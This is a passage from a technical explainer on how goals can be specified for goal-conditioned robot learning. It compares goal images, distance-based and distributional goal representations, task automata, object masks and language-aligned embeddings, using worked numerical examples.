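Without the video, the autoencoder did best on the drawers and button, but its success rate fell from 52% to 12% when the video was playing, probably because reconstruction favours large features such as a moving background. Bisimulation's success rate fell from 44% to 32%, so it was much more robust than the autoencoder but evidently didn't ignore the video altogether.

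A moving video may also be easier to learn to ignore than a pair of blinds. The video changes during every attempt, so training includes many goals that can still be reached even though the background doesn't match. The blinds nearly always match, as they do with hindsight relabeling.

### Describing a goal by its distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose an embedding that contains no description of how the goal looks. It lists how far away the goal is from every state:

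φ(*g*) = [*d*\*(*s*₁, *g*), *d*\*(*s*₂, *g*), ..., *d*\*(*s*_K, *g*)]

If nothing is random, *d*\*(*s*, *g*) is the smallest number of steps from *s* to *g*. Suppose a mug can stand in three places in a row, one step apart, and the coaster is in the third. The list of distances to the goal "mug on the coaster" is then [2, 1, 0].

They prove that this list has two properties. The first, *sufficiency*, means that the list contains everything a robot needs to know about the goal to reach it as fast as possible. A robot that knows what its actions do can look up the distance for the state each action would lead to, and choose the action with the smallest distance. If the mug is in the first place, pushing it to the right gives a distance of 1 and leaving it there gives 2, so the robot pushes it.

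The second property, *noise invariance*, means that two images of the same underlying state have the same list. The theorem assumes that each image has one underlying state, such as the true positions of the robot's arm and the objects, and that the robot reaches its goal when its underlying state matches the goal's. If the underlying state leaves out the blinds, then "mug on the coaster, blinds open" and "mug on the coaster, blinds shut" are the same goal, so every starting point is equally far from both. If it includes the blinds and the robot can't move them, the robot can reach at most one of these goals from any starting point, so their lists differ.

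The invariance therefore comes from the test for reaching a goal. The list ignores whatever that test already ignores, and the theorem doesn't show how a robot could find out that the blinds are one of those things.

Real environments have too many states to list, so Park and colleagues train a network to approximate the distances. It embeds the current state as ψ(*s*) and the goal as φ(*g*), usually with 256 numbers each, then multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. The policy then receives φ(*g*) as its goal. During this training, only a state that exactly matches the goal earns the reward for success.

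On 13 *OGBench* tasks that use measurements instead of images, the method succeeded in an average of 41% of attempts, compared with 34% for policies that received the goal unprocessed. Its results on image tasks were more uneven:

| Image task | Unprocessed goal image | Dual representation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 66% | 78% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 26% | 40% |
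| Moving one cube | 53% | 58% |
| Moving two cubes | 9% | 9% |
| Rearranging everyday objects | 25% | 26% |
| Button puzzle, 3 by 3 | 22% | 0% |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 4 | 65% | 0% |

The dual representation matched or beat the unprocessed images on five of the seven tasks. However, it averaged 30% over all seven, compared with 38% for the unprocessed images, because it failed completely at the puzzles. In these puzzles, pressing a button changes the colour of that button and its neighbours, and the robot has to produce a given pattern.

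The researchers traced the failure to when the network combines the goal image with the current view. A policy given the raw goal image can stack it on the current view and compare the two point by point. A policy given a separate goal embedding can't do this, and policies given the raw goal image also scored 0% when they had to process the two images separately. A network that approximates the list of exact distances can therefore fail at a task that depends on small details, even though the exact list is sufficient in theory.

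These success rates don't show how much the representation ignores. In a small version of the button puzzle, where the researchers could calculate exact distances, the robot learned much faster with a list of 64 of them than with the original description of the goal. They note that the full list carries the same information as the original in this puzzle. None of that information was irrelevant, so the improvement came from arranging it more usefully.

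Their direct test of invariance added random noise to the goals in three environments. Performance fell less with the dual representation than with the unprocessed goals. This result is relevant to images from a grainy camera, but different lighting or rearranged furniture changes a photograph more systematically than random noise does.

### What the robot can change and what the person cares about

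Suppose these methods worked perfectly and ignored everything that the robot can't influence. They would still keep the spoon.

The dual representation lets us calculate the effect. Suppose the robot needs 5 steps to put the mug on the coaster and 8 to move the spoon between the table and the drawer. One person's goal image shows the mug on the coaster and the spoon on the table. Another person's is the same, except that the spoon is out of sight in the drawer.

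| Current scene | Steps to the goal with the spoon on the table | Steps to the goal with the spoon in the drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mug off the coaster, spoon on the table | 5 | 13 |
| Mug off the coaster, spoon in the drawer | 13 | 5 |
| Mug on the coaster, spoon on the table | 0 | 8 |
| Mug on the coaster, spoon in the drawer | 8 | 0 |

The columns are the dual representations of the two goals. They differ, so the spoon is part of each goal even if neither person cares about it. If the first person's spoon is in the drawer, the robot takes 13 steps on a job that person would consider finished after 5. It might fetch the spoon first, because only a complete match earns a reward. If it can't grip the spoon, it may never finish, much as the goal-image policy at the counter kept rearranging objects. Bisimulation has the same problem, because its reward also requires an exact match.

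Better training can't fix this, because these methods are meant to produce a robot that can reach *any* goal, and somebody might want the spoon on the table. If an embedding gave both goal images the same numbers, a policy that depended on it would behave identically for both. With the mug on the coaster and the spoon on the table, the robot should stop for the first goal and put the spoon away for the second, so the policy would get one of them wrong. An embedding that is sufficient for every goal must therefore keep every feature that the robot can change.

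What the robot can change and what the person cares about are separate questions, and the robot's own experience answers only the first:

| | The person cares | The person doesn't care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot can change it | Whether the mug is on the coaster | The spoon, the pose of the robot's arm |
| The robot can't change it | The colour of the mug | The daylight, a video in the background |

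These methods are suited to keeping the mug's position and ignoring the daylight, but, like an encoder that keeps only what affects the next state, they also keep the arm's pose and can lose the mug's colour. In the illustrations by Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, the network treated drawers of different colours as equivalent, which helps if the user wants any drawer closed but not if they want the red one closed. Colour is less likely to be lost when a red mug and a blue mug are on the same table, because the robot can choose which one to move, and the two outcomes are different states with different distances. It is easier to lose when the example comes from another scene.

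The division between the two rows also depends on the robot. An arm bolted to a table can't reach the blinds, so for that arm they belong in the same row as the daylight. A household robot can pull the cord, so if it matches the goal image, it will open the blinds before it treats the mug task as finished. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues write that a robot can always ignore some features beyond its control, but that deciding what else is relevant requires knowledge of the task and the current state. As robots become more capable, they can control more incidental details, so filtering out what they can't control removes less.

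Their before-and-after pictures partly solve the problem. If the spoon lies in the same place in both pictures, the difference between them contains no movement of the spoon, so the robot should leave its own spoon wherever it is, and nobody has to decide whether the spoon matters. But the arm will usually have moved between the pictures, and the person may have bumped the spoon while moving the mug, as Bui and colleagues suspect happened with their blocks. The difference then includes the bump, and to exclude it the person has to supply something the pictures lack, such as a sentence about the mug or a mask that covers the spoon.

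## Goals that no single picture can show

Even if a robot knew which objects in a goal image mattered, the image might still be unable to express the goal. If the task is to put an item in a box, the robot has to succeed wherever the box is, but the image shows the box in only one place.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* gives the example of folding the laundry, a goal that many different states would satisfy. Its experiments use a game that generates a new world for every attempt. The agent never sees the same observation twice, so a goal defined as one particular observation is meaningless. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) notes that the agent can't change most properties of a scene, such as the colours and sizes of most objects.

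Five kinds of goal cause trouble:

| Kind of goal | Example | What one picture shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial goal | The pole is balanced, wherever the cart is | The cart in one place |
| Relation | The item is in the box, wherever the box is | The box in one place |
| Disjunction | The mug is on either shelf | The mug on one shelf |
| Absence | No cup is on the floor | A floor with no cup, no shoes and no cat |
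| Order or history | The robot rinses the mug before putting it on the coaster | The mug on the coaster |

### Partial goals

A system can express a partial goal by leaving out some of the numbers that describe the scene, so one scene can satisfy several goals at once. In an example from *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022), a single arrangement achieves both "move the red cylinder here" and "move the green cylinder there".

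Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a goal that specifies every part of the state. They trained an embedding in which the distance between two states approximates the smallest number of actions needed to get from one to the other. One of their tests was CartPole, a standard simulated problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The state is four numbers giving the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of turn. They chose [0, 0, 0, 0] as the goal, which requires the cart to stand still in the centre, although the task's own reward depends only on balancing the pole.

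They gave a learning agent extra reward for getting closer to this goal. This helped on a problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, but not on CartPole. It did no harm on CartPole either, because the form of extra reward they used can't change which policy is best. They also built a planner that used only the distance to the goal, and it earned about as much on CartPole as the learning agent did. The pole can be balanced while the cart is centred, so requiring a centred cart does little harm in this case.

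### Why relations are harder

Suppose a box and an item can each be anywhere along a line, and the goal image shows both at position 4. The item is packed when it is at the same position as the box. The table shows scores for three scenes, calculated as the negative squared distance from the goal image using both positions or only one. The scores in the last column are based on the squared distance between the item and the box, not on the goal image.

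| Scene | Both positions | Item only | Box only | Item relative to box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box at 8, item at 8 (packed) | −32 | −16 | −16 | 0 |
| Box at 4, item at 5 (not packed) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Box at 8, item at 4 (not packed) | −16 | 0 | −16 | −16 |

When both positions count, the correct packing gets the worst score of the three. Dropping one position doesn't help, because at least one of the failures still scores better than the correct packing. Only the last column ranks the scenes correctly, and someone has to know that the difference between the two positions is what matters in order to use it.

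### Replacing the goal with a distribution

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, also use packing as an example of a task that no single state can represent. They replace the goal state with a *goal distribution*, which assigns a probability density *p*_g(*s*) to every state *s*. The reward is the logarithm of this density:

*r*(*s*) = log *p*_g(*s*)

The policy takes the parameters of the distribution as input instead of a goal image, so a person can change the task by changing the parameters.

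They show that goal distributions can represent any reward that depends only on the state. Given a reward *r*(*s*), let *p*_g(*s*) = *e*^r(*s*) / *Z*, where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then log *p*_g(*s*) = *r*(*s*) − log *Z*, which differs from the original reward by the same constant in every state. For example, rewards of 0, −1 and −3 in three states give probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Their logarithms are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, so the gaps between the rewards stay the same. (The argument requires *Z* to be finite. It also requires all attempts to last equally long, because a constant penalty per step would otherwise favour short attempts.)

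This shows that a suitable distribution exists, but a policy needs a manageable list of numbers as input. The designer therefore has to choose a family of distributions, which limits the goals anyone can give the robot.

The simplest family in *DisCo RL* is the Gaussian, or bell curve. It has a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Leaving out constants, the reward is

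*r*(*s*) = −½ (*s* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*s* − *μ*)

A person can specify the goal with success examples. The software then finds the distribution parameters that make the examples most probable, which for a Gaussian are the examples' mean and covariance.

Suppose the person packs the item with the box at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the item lands 0.1 to one side or the other of the box's centre. The box's average position is 5 and its variance is 5, while the item's offset from the box has a variance of only 0.01. If the offset is unrelated to the box's position, the reward is

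−½ [ (box − 5)² / 5 + (item − box)² / 0.01 ]

A correct packing at 8 now scores −0.9, while the box at 4 with the item at 5 scores −50.1, because the covariance captures the relation between box and item without anyone having to specify it.

However, the formula also favours one position for the box. A correct packing at 5 scores 0, so a robot that has packed the item at 8 can earn more by dragging the box towards 5. The person has no preference for 5, which is the average of the places they happened to use.

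Nasiriany and colleagues reduce such effects by setting entries of *Σ*⁻¹ smaller than 0.25 to zero. This removes from the reward any distractor whose position varies independently with a variance above 4. It doesn't remove the preference for 5 in the packing example, because that preference is part of an entry of about 100. The effect of the cutoff also depends on the units. An object whose position has a standard deviation of 30 cm has an inverse variance of about 0.001 in centimetres and about 11 in metres.

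### Either shelf

Suppose a mug can go on a shelf at height 0 or a shelf at height 10, and it is on each shelf in half of the success examples. The Gaussian that best fits these examples has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. A mug on either shelf scores −0.5, while a mug held in the air at height 5 gets the best score, 0. The 0.25 cutoff sets the inverse variance of 0.04 to zero, so every height scores the same, even heights with no shelf.

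A *Gaussian mixture* can represent the disjunction because it combines several bell curves. With one curve on each shelf and a standard deviation of 1, the log-density is about −1.6 at either shelf and −13.4 at height 5. Nasiriany and colleagues use mixtures of four curves, so a fifth shelf would have to share a curve with another shelf.

Even a good mixture doesn't quite match the goal set. The person would accept either shelf equally, but a density gives a higher score to the shelf that appears more often in the examples. If 60% of the examples show the lower shelf, a mug there earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, more reward per step than a mug on the upper shelf, so a robot that has already put the mug on the upper shelf might move it down.

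Steccanella and Jonsson suggest, but didn't test, a simpler approach for two goals, which is to measure the distance to the nearer one. The score is then 0 at either shelf and −5 halfway between them, regardless of how many examples show each shelf.

*Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) uses goal sets to steer a simulated car. A model trained on recordings of an expert driver estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a given path. The planner searches for the most expert-like path that ends in the goal set, which can be a list of points, a chain of line segments or a whole region. The goal can also be a Gaussian mixture centred on a list of points, which favours paths that end near any one of the points but doesn't require the car to reach one.

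In a town with traffic where the model hadn't trained, the car reached its destination without a collision in 84% of attempts with points, 88% with line segments or regions, and 100% with the mixture. The red-light violation rate was 54% with regions but 12% with the mixture, so cars that reach the goal set can still behave quite differently.

In another test, half of the points in the mixture were randomly displaced copies of the others. Success fell from 100% to 70% in the training town and to 50% in the new one. The car could often still reach its destination because the driving model penalized implausible paths. With only a list of goal images, the planner could not tell which ones were mistakes.

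### Absences

A photograph of a clear floor is an example of "no cup on the floor", but also of "no shoes on the floor" and "no cat on the floor". More photographs of clear floors don't show which absence matters, but a photograph of a cup on an otherwise clear floor, labelled as a failure, shows that the cup's absence does.

A goal distribution can also fail when the goal is to keep an object out of some place. Suppose a cup may stand anywhere from 0 to 10 along a hallway, except within 1 of a doorway at 5. If the success examples are spread evenly over the permitted places, their mean is 5, so a single Gaussian fitted to them gives the highest reward to a cup in the middle of the doorway.

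Steccanella and Jonsson propose avoiding forbidden states by maximizing the distance from them while pursuing another goal. This would keep the cup out of the doorway, but it would also reward moving a cup farther away, from 8 to 10, which the person doesn't care about. A fixed penalty for being inside the forbidden area more accurately expresses the goal of keeping the cup out.

*Deep Imitative Models* tests something similar by marking potholes on a map as penalties for the planner. Without the penalties, the car hit 177 of 230 potholes in the training town and 82 of 154 in a new town; with them, it hit 10 and 35. But its success at reaching the destination fell from 100% to 90% in the training town and 70% in the new one, and it spent more time in the wrong lane. The map marked exactly what to avoid, which no picture of a successful arrival could have shown.

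A camera image may also not show whether a cup was put away or hidden, since the floor looks just as clear with the cup under the sofa as with it in a cupboard.

### Relabeling with a distribution

Nasiriany and colleagues train their policy with a version of hindsight relabeling. They take a later state from the same attempt and use it as the mean of a new goal distribution, rather than as the goal itself. They draw the covariance at random from those already used in training.

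Suppose an attempt to pack the item leaves the box at 8 and the item at 3. With the packing covariance, relabeling turns this attempt into practice at keeping the item 5 units to the left of the box. With a covariance that is narrow only for the item, it becomes practice at putting the item at 3, wherever the box is. The covariances add information about what matters, which ordinary relabeling lacks, but someone first has to specify them or provide examples from which to calculate them.

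The researchers tested the method in simulation with 30 to 50 success examples per task. In one task, a robot arm had to move a red object into a box and ignore three other objects, with a Gaussian as the goal. In another, an agent had to move an object to any one of four places, with a four-part mixture as the goal. In the third, which used camera images, the arm had to move its hand to a fixed position despite visual distractions, with a Gaussian over the codes of a variational autoencoder as the goal.

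The method often did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, and it consistently outperformed VICE. The researchers suggest that VICE often failed because it was designed for hundreds or thousands of examples. They matched each family of distributions to its task, such as four curves for four places, so the experiments don't show what happens when a designer picks the wrong family.

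The Gaussian over image codes is also limited because it has a variance for each number in the code but no covariances between them. It can represent "the item is in the box" only if some number in the code already encodes the item's position relative to the box, and nothing in the autoencoder's training ensures this.

### Learning which part of a final scene matters now

Nasiriany and colleagues also use goal distributions to divide long tasks into stages. For example, a robot arranging four blocks to match a final scene can place the red block first, and the positions of the other blocks don't matter during that stage. For each stage, the researchers collect 30 to 50 pairs of states. Each pair contains the final arrangement and a state in which the stage is complete, such as one with the red block in its final position and the other blocks anywhere.

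They fit one Gaussian to the pairs. A standard formula then gives the distribution of intermediate states for any new final scene. Suppose each block's position has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5 in both the intermediate and final states. If the red block's two positions have a covariance of 4.99, a final position of 8 gives an intermediate goal with a mean of about 8 and a variance of about 0.02. A block whose two positions are unrelated keeps a variance of 5, so its position counts for little. The robot can therefore learn from the pairs which part of the final scene matters at each stage, and apply this to final scenes it hasn't seen.

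In three simulated environments, this method completed more stages than VICE or ordinary hindsight relabeling. The policy with ordinary relabeling didn't receive the pairs and had to reach the whole final state at once. Much of its disadvantage probably comes from the missing stages. Relabeling both the mean and the covariance sped up learning, and the mean mattered more. The box stayed in a fixed place in the block task, so the experiment didn't test packing into a box that moves.

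### What a representation can express and what the examples establish

A success classifier can represent "either shelf" because a neural network can give high scores to two separate groups of images. It learns to do so only if both shelves appear in the examples. (VICE's ANY query doesn't supply a missing shelf, because it allows a choice of times, not of outcomes.) The next table shows which heights get the best scores in the shelf example:

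| Goal representation | All examples at height 0 | Half at height 0, half at height 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single Gaussian | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture or classifier | 0 | 0 and 10 |

In the first column, both representations are too narrow, and more examples from the same shelf won't change that. In the second, the examples are good but the Gaussian can't represent what they have in common. Adding correct examples from the upper shelf makes a robot with a single Gaussian worse, because before that it could at least put the mug on the lower shelf. A designer who sees the robot fail therefore needs to know whether the examples or the representation caused the failure.

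A system with a more expressive representation also needs more evidence to identify the goal. If the box is at 2 and the spoon at 7 in one example, and the box is at 4 and the spoon at 9 in another, the examples fit the goal "the spoon is 5 units to the right of the box". A system that can't represent relations can't infer this goal. Twenty objects on a line form 190 pairs, and the positions in every pair are perfectly correlated across any two examples between which all the objects have moved.

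A set of *n* examples varies in at most *n* − 1 independent directions. If ten numbers describe a scene and a person supplies five examples, at least six independent combinations of those numbers stay constant, and a fitted Gaussian treats each of them as a strict requirement. Thirty varied examples can avoid this problem for scenes described by fewer than 30 numbers, but chance correlations remain. Two unrelated numbers will typically still have a correlation of about 0.2 or −0.2 over 30 examples.

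A mixture or classifier also needs a rule for states that fall between the examples. Photos of mugs at heights 0 and 10 fit both "either shelf" and "any height from 0 to 10". As more examples arrive at only those two heights, the size principle increasingly favours "either shelf", provided that the person would have photographed heights in between if they were acceptable.

### Many goal states for one plug

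Some tasks can end successfully in so many ways that the robot can help to collect examples of success. In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) trained two simulated robot arms to pick up a pair of hanging cables and insert the 3.5 mm audio plug on one into the socket on the other. Many final positions of the arms and cables count as success, but a scene can be very close to a successful one even though the plug isn't in the socket.

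The robot has a database of goal states, which starts with the final states of people's successful demonstrations and grows whenever the robot succeeds. Before each attempt, the software picks a random goal from the database and gives it to the policy. The reward depends on the simulator's own test of whether the task is done, so the robot gets the reward even if it ends in a different successful state from the one it was given.

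Davchev and colleagues compared this growing database with a single goal state and with a fixed set of goal states taken from the demonstrations. The growing database led to faster learning and better final performance. This supports using many goal states for a task that can end in many ways, although the comparison covers only one task.

The larger headline result comes mainly from a different choice, the source of the substitute goals used in hindsight relabeling. With 55 demonstrations, the full method inserted the plug in 79% of attempts, compared with 18% for the better of two standard forms of relabeling. The full method takes its substitute goals from the demonstrations, so the robot practises stages that lead to a successful insertion, while the standard methods take them from the robot's own attempts.

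The database works partly because the goals in these experiments were hand-designed measurements that already captured the relevant relations, including the distance between the cable tips, their alignment, and the distance from the tip to the bottom of the socket. Two insertions in different parts of the workspace have similar measurements, although their pictures would differ. When the researchers replaced the measurements with a learned embedding, performance on the insertion task was much lower.

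The simulator's test also keeps failures out of the database. On a real robot, a person or a success classifier would have to decide which endings to add, and the robot would use any false positive as a goal in later attempts.

### Order and history

A picture of a mug on a coaster doesn't show whether the robot rinsed the mug first. More pictures of the outcome don't help if a rinsed mug looks the same as an unrinsed one.

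The difficulty also affects rewards that don't come from pictures. Suppose the robot earns *a* for each step with the mug in the sink, *c* for each step with it on the coaster, and less anywhere else. If *a* is greater than *c*, a robot with enough time does best by leaving the mug in the sink. If *c* is at least *a*, going straight to the coaster earns at least as much as a detour to the sink. So no choice of *a* and *c* makes the intended route the only best one.

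Researchers call a reward *Markov* if it depends on the present state and action but not on what happened before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three general ways of defining a task and proves that each can define tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also provides algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and detect when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express certain classes of task, including some with several objectives. The proof in *DisCo RL* doesn't contradict these results, because it covers only tasks that already have a reward based on the state.

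Some conditions on the path don't require memory. Avoiding collisions throughout a journey, which Fu and colleagues give as a use for VICE's ALL query, only requires a car to avoid them at every moment. Rinsing before serving does require memory, because the robot should serve only if it has already rinsed.

Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a task in the form of a *deterministic finite automaton*. This is a set of stages with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. For the mug, the automaton could be:

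| Current stage | Mug under running water | Mug on coaster | Mug broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not rinsed | Go to "rinsed" | Stay | Go to "failed" |
| Rinsed | Stay | Go to "done" | Go to "failed" |

The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching "done", −1 for reaching "failed" and 0 otherwise. If it puts an unrinsed mug on the coaster, the stage doesn't change, so the reward is 0.

A goal image stays the same throughout an attempt, but this task changes as the robot makes progress. Once the robot has rinsed the mug, the policy receives only the remaining task, which is to put the mug on the coaster without breaking it. The same camera view can therefore lead to different actions before and after rinsing. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), which uses a similar kind of automaton, points out that the policy doesn't need the full history, because the current stage captures the part of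 the history that affects the reward.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues train a network to turn each automaton into an embedding for the policy. Two automata can have different diagrams but describe the same task, so the network has to learn to ignore differences that don't affect the task. It learns a bisimulation distance between automata, like the one for images, based on the sequence of events that separates the two automata most.

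They prove that two automata get the same embedding exactly when they describe the same task, if the network is large enough and trained to the optimum. In a test on sampled automata, no two different tasks shared an embedding, even though some automata had 11 to 20 stages and training had used at most 10. Policies also learned better with these embeddings than with the researchers' earlier ones. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) extends the general approach to instructions in a temporal logic, which can produce infinitely many possible stages. It builds each stage's embedding from logical formulas attached to that stage.

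### Connecting events to observations

These methods need a *labelling function*, which determines which events hold in each state. Yalcinkaya and colleagues assume the system already has one. Their proof concerns the embedding of the automaton, so it does not guarantee that the robot will recognize a mug on a coaster.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) defines a separate goal set for each event, so an automaton with three events needs three goal sets. Each set contains all the states where the labelling function outputs that event. If a designer trains a classifier to detect "mug on coaster" from photographs, the definition of that event can include the blinds and the spoon, just as it can when the mug on the coaster is the whole task.

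According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a labelling function must also preserve enough information about the history to determine the reward and whether the attempt is over. A label for "mug in sink" isn't enough for the rinsing task, because the robot could put the mug in a dry sink and take it out again.

Errors can last longer here than in an ordinary reward. Suppose the detector for running water gives a false positive in 1% of frames, and the errors are independent. Over 100 frames, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower. A single false positive moves the task to "rinsed", and no later frame moves it back. The robot can then put the dirty mug on the coaster and receive the full reward.

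## Adding words, masks or edits to say what matters

Even when a task is broken into events, the photographs that define each event are still ambiguous, so a person has to add information the photographs lack. RT-Sketch lets them leave objects out of a drawing, and Singh and colleagues let them judge some of the robot's results. A person can also mark an object, compare scenes, describe the change they want, or have software edit the robot's current view.

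### Marking the object

An *object mask* is a black-and-white image that marks which pixels belong to an object. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a mask instead of a goal image. At every step, the software finds the target object in the image from a camera near the robot's gripper and adds the object's mask as an extra layer. The policy receives the three latest images with their masks.

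A mask looks much the same whether the target is a banana or a toy duck, so the policy doesn't have to learn what each target looks like. It also excludes the blinds and the spoon from the goal, although both remain visible in the camera image.

The mask can supply the reward too. Because the camera moves with the gripper, the target fills more of the image as the gripper gets closer. If the mask covers a fraction *f* of the image, the reward for that step is

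*r* = 2 / (1 + *e*^(−10*f*)) − 1

A mask that covers 1% of the image gives a reward of 0.05, one that covers 10% gives 0.46, and one that covers half gives 0.99. The formula exaggerates differences between small masks, which helps the robot when the target is far away. If the camera were fixed to the wall, the mask wouldn't grow as the gripper approached, so the designer would need a different formula.

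The main test used two simulated arms and 20 everyday objects, five of which the researchers held out of training. The gripper had to come within 10 cm of one object among several on a table. With masks taken directly from the simulator, the arms succeeded in 99.9% of attempts for both familiar and new objects, compared with about 99% when given the target's exact 3D position. They learned poorly when given a written description, an arbitrary code or a picture of the target. The picture showed the object in close-up rather than a finished scene, so the experiment compares ways of identifying an object and doesn't test goal images in the usual sense.

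A mask of the mug doesn't show where the mug should go, so a designer may have to specify that separately. In the researchers' second task, an arm had to lift an object 30 cm above the table. The mask guided the gripper to the object, and the robot earned the mask reward only when the object was between its fingers. Once both fingers touched the object, the software blanked the mask and switched to a reward based on height, which the programmer had written by hand to specify the lift. Nine of eleven training runs with the mask reached a success rate above 90%, compared with two of eleven runs that used 3D positions and a distance reward.

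Outside a simulator, the software has to find the object itself. *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes tests with Detic and Grounding DINO, two pretrained networks that find objects by name. A policy trained in simulation controlled a real arm using masks from Grounding DINO. The arm reached familiar objects in 96% of attempts and two sets of new objects in 92% each, with 25 attempts per set. An attempt succeeded if the arm came within 15 cm of the object, so the results show that it approached the right object but not that it could pick it up.

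The detector matters more when its masks also determine the reward, because a false mask can then reward the robot for pursuing the wrong thing. Another real arm practised from scratch with four objects on a table. It learned to reach them in 60,000 steps when Detic supplied the masks. It failed with Grounding DINO because that detector often marked things that weren't the target, and the robot pursued the reward from those masks.

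### Comparing scenes on named factors

In weakly supervised control, a person names the properties that matter, such as the mug's horizontal position. The person then compares pairs of images on each property, for instance by saying in which one the mug is further to the right. A network learns from these answers to represent each property as a separate number. The robot can then practise reaching particular values of these numbers instead of whole images, so a goal doesn't have to include the lighting.

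Comparisons rule out incidental details more directly than success examples do. Suppose an unrelated detail differs between the two pictures in every pair and varies independently of the mug's position. It has a 1/2 chance of matching each answer, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten in a row. As with photographs, this calculation fails if the detail and the mug's position vary together. If the mug is always further right in the evening pictures, the network may learn the time of day instead of the mug's position.

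The answers establish an order but not a scale. If the mug is further right in each successive picture, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 fit the answers as well as 1, 2 and 30 do. A similarity score based on these numbers is best when every property matches the goal, but the comparisons don't determine how to weigh a centimetre of misplacement against a few degrees of rotation.

The person also has to choose useful properties in advance. For example, to specify that "the mug is on the coaster, wherever the coaster is", they have to name the distance between the two objects. If the list of properties includes the spoon because another task needs it, they still have to say whether the spoon matters this time.

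### Matching an instruction to a change

An instruction in words can specify what matters for each task, but someone has to attach instructions to the robot's training recordings. Goal images take less work to obtain because any later frame in a recording can serve as one. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, a method that combines instructions and goal images and was trained on about 7,000 recordings with instructions and 47,000 without.

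GRIF has one network that embeds instructions and another that embeds a pair of images, the current view and the goal. Both kinds of embedding feed into the same policy. If "put the spoon on the towel" and a pair of images showing that change have similar embeddings, the policy can learn the movement from recordings that have no instructions and later perform it when given the instruction.

The networks learn this through *contrastive learning*. Training rewards them for giving an instruction and the images from its own recording similar embeddings, and for keeping that instruction's embedding away from those of other recordings. In outline, the loss for one instruction is

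loss = −log( *e*^(similarity to its own images) / sum of *e*^(similarity) over all the images compared )

When He and Myers drew the other recordings at random, the networks often matched instructions to scenes instead of tasks. If every other recording comes from a different kitchen, recognizing the kitchen is enough to find the right match. He and Myers therefore took up to half of the other recordings from the same scene as the right match. If 50 of 100 others show the same kitchen, recognizing it still leaves 51 candidates, so the networks have to learn something about the task.

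He and Myers match instructions to pairs of images because instructions often describe a change. Using a pair also makes it easier to leave out incidental detail. Suppose only two of the 20 features in the mug scene, the mug's position and the arm's pose, differ between the current view and the goal image. If the task concerns only what changed, the blinds and the spoon can be ignored because they look the same in both images. That leaves 2² = 4 ways to choose the features that matter, instead of the million readings of the goal image alone.

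The words can then help to exclude the arm. If several recordings with the instruction "put the mug on the coaster" end with the arm in different places, the network has to give all of them embeddings close to that of the same sentence. Keeping the final arm pose would make this harder. (This follows from the training objective, and He and Myers don't report a test of which details the embeddings keep.)

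A change doesn't show which things have to stay as they were. A vase beside the coaster and a crumb both look the same before and after. The person probably wants the vase to stay upright and doesn't care about the crumb, but neither the change nor the instruction indicates this.

The researchers tested GRIF on a real robot with 15 tasks in three scenes, using both familiar and new instructions. They report the results in words, without success rates. A policy trained only on recordings with instructions completed none of the tasks. Adding the recordings without instructions, but not aligning the embeddings, gave reasonable success on common instructions and poor results on more complex ones. A simpler form of alignment improved the robot's handling of objects but did poorly on new instructions, and GRIF generalized best.

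GRIF started from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, which the researchers adapted to take two images at once. The simpler alignment method had no such pretraining, so some of GRIF's advantage may come from CLIP's representations of words and objects rather than from matching instructions to changes between images. However, Myers and He report that aligning language with changes worked significantly better than the usual alignment with single images.

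Whether words help also depends on which part of the task they describe. He and Myers say that GRIF is poorly suited to instructions such as "pour the water slowly", because pictures taken before and after the task don't show the speed.

### Editing the current view

An image editor can turn an instruction into a specific arrangement by editing the robot's current view to show the mug on the coaster. If it changes nothing else, the rest of the goal image already matches the room, including the blinds, the lighting and the spoon's position.

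This solves several earlier problems. In the pixel example, the misplaced mug would account for the whole initial distance of 18, and the light would add nothing. In the spoon example, a robot that found the spoon in the drawer would get a goal image with the spoon still there, and could finish in 5 steps instead of 13. The editor doesn't need information about whether the spoon is relevant, as long as it leaves the spoon unchanged.

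The robot's arm remains a problem because it has to move during the task. If the editor leaves the arm in its starting pose, a policy that tries to match the whole picture has to return it there. If the editor moves the arm, the new pose is one the person never requested. The edit also puts the mug in one exact spot on the coaster, even if the person would accept any spot.

SGE-Goal, the method that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, uses two masks to control the edit:

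1. Pretrained networks find the object named in the instruction and mark its current position.
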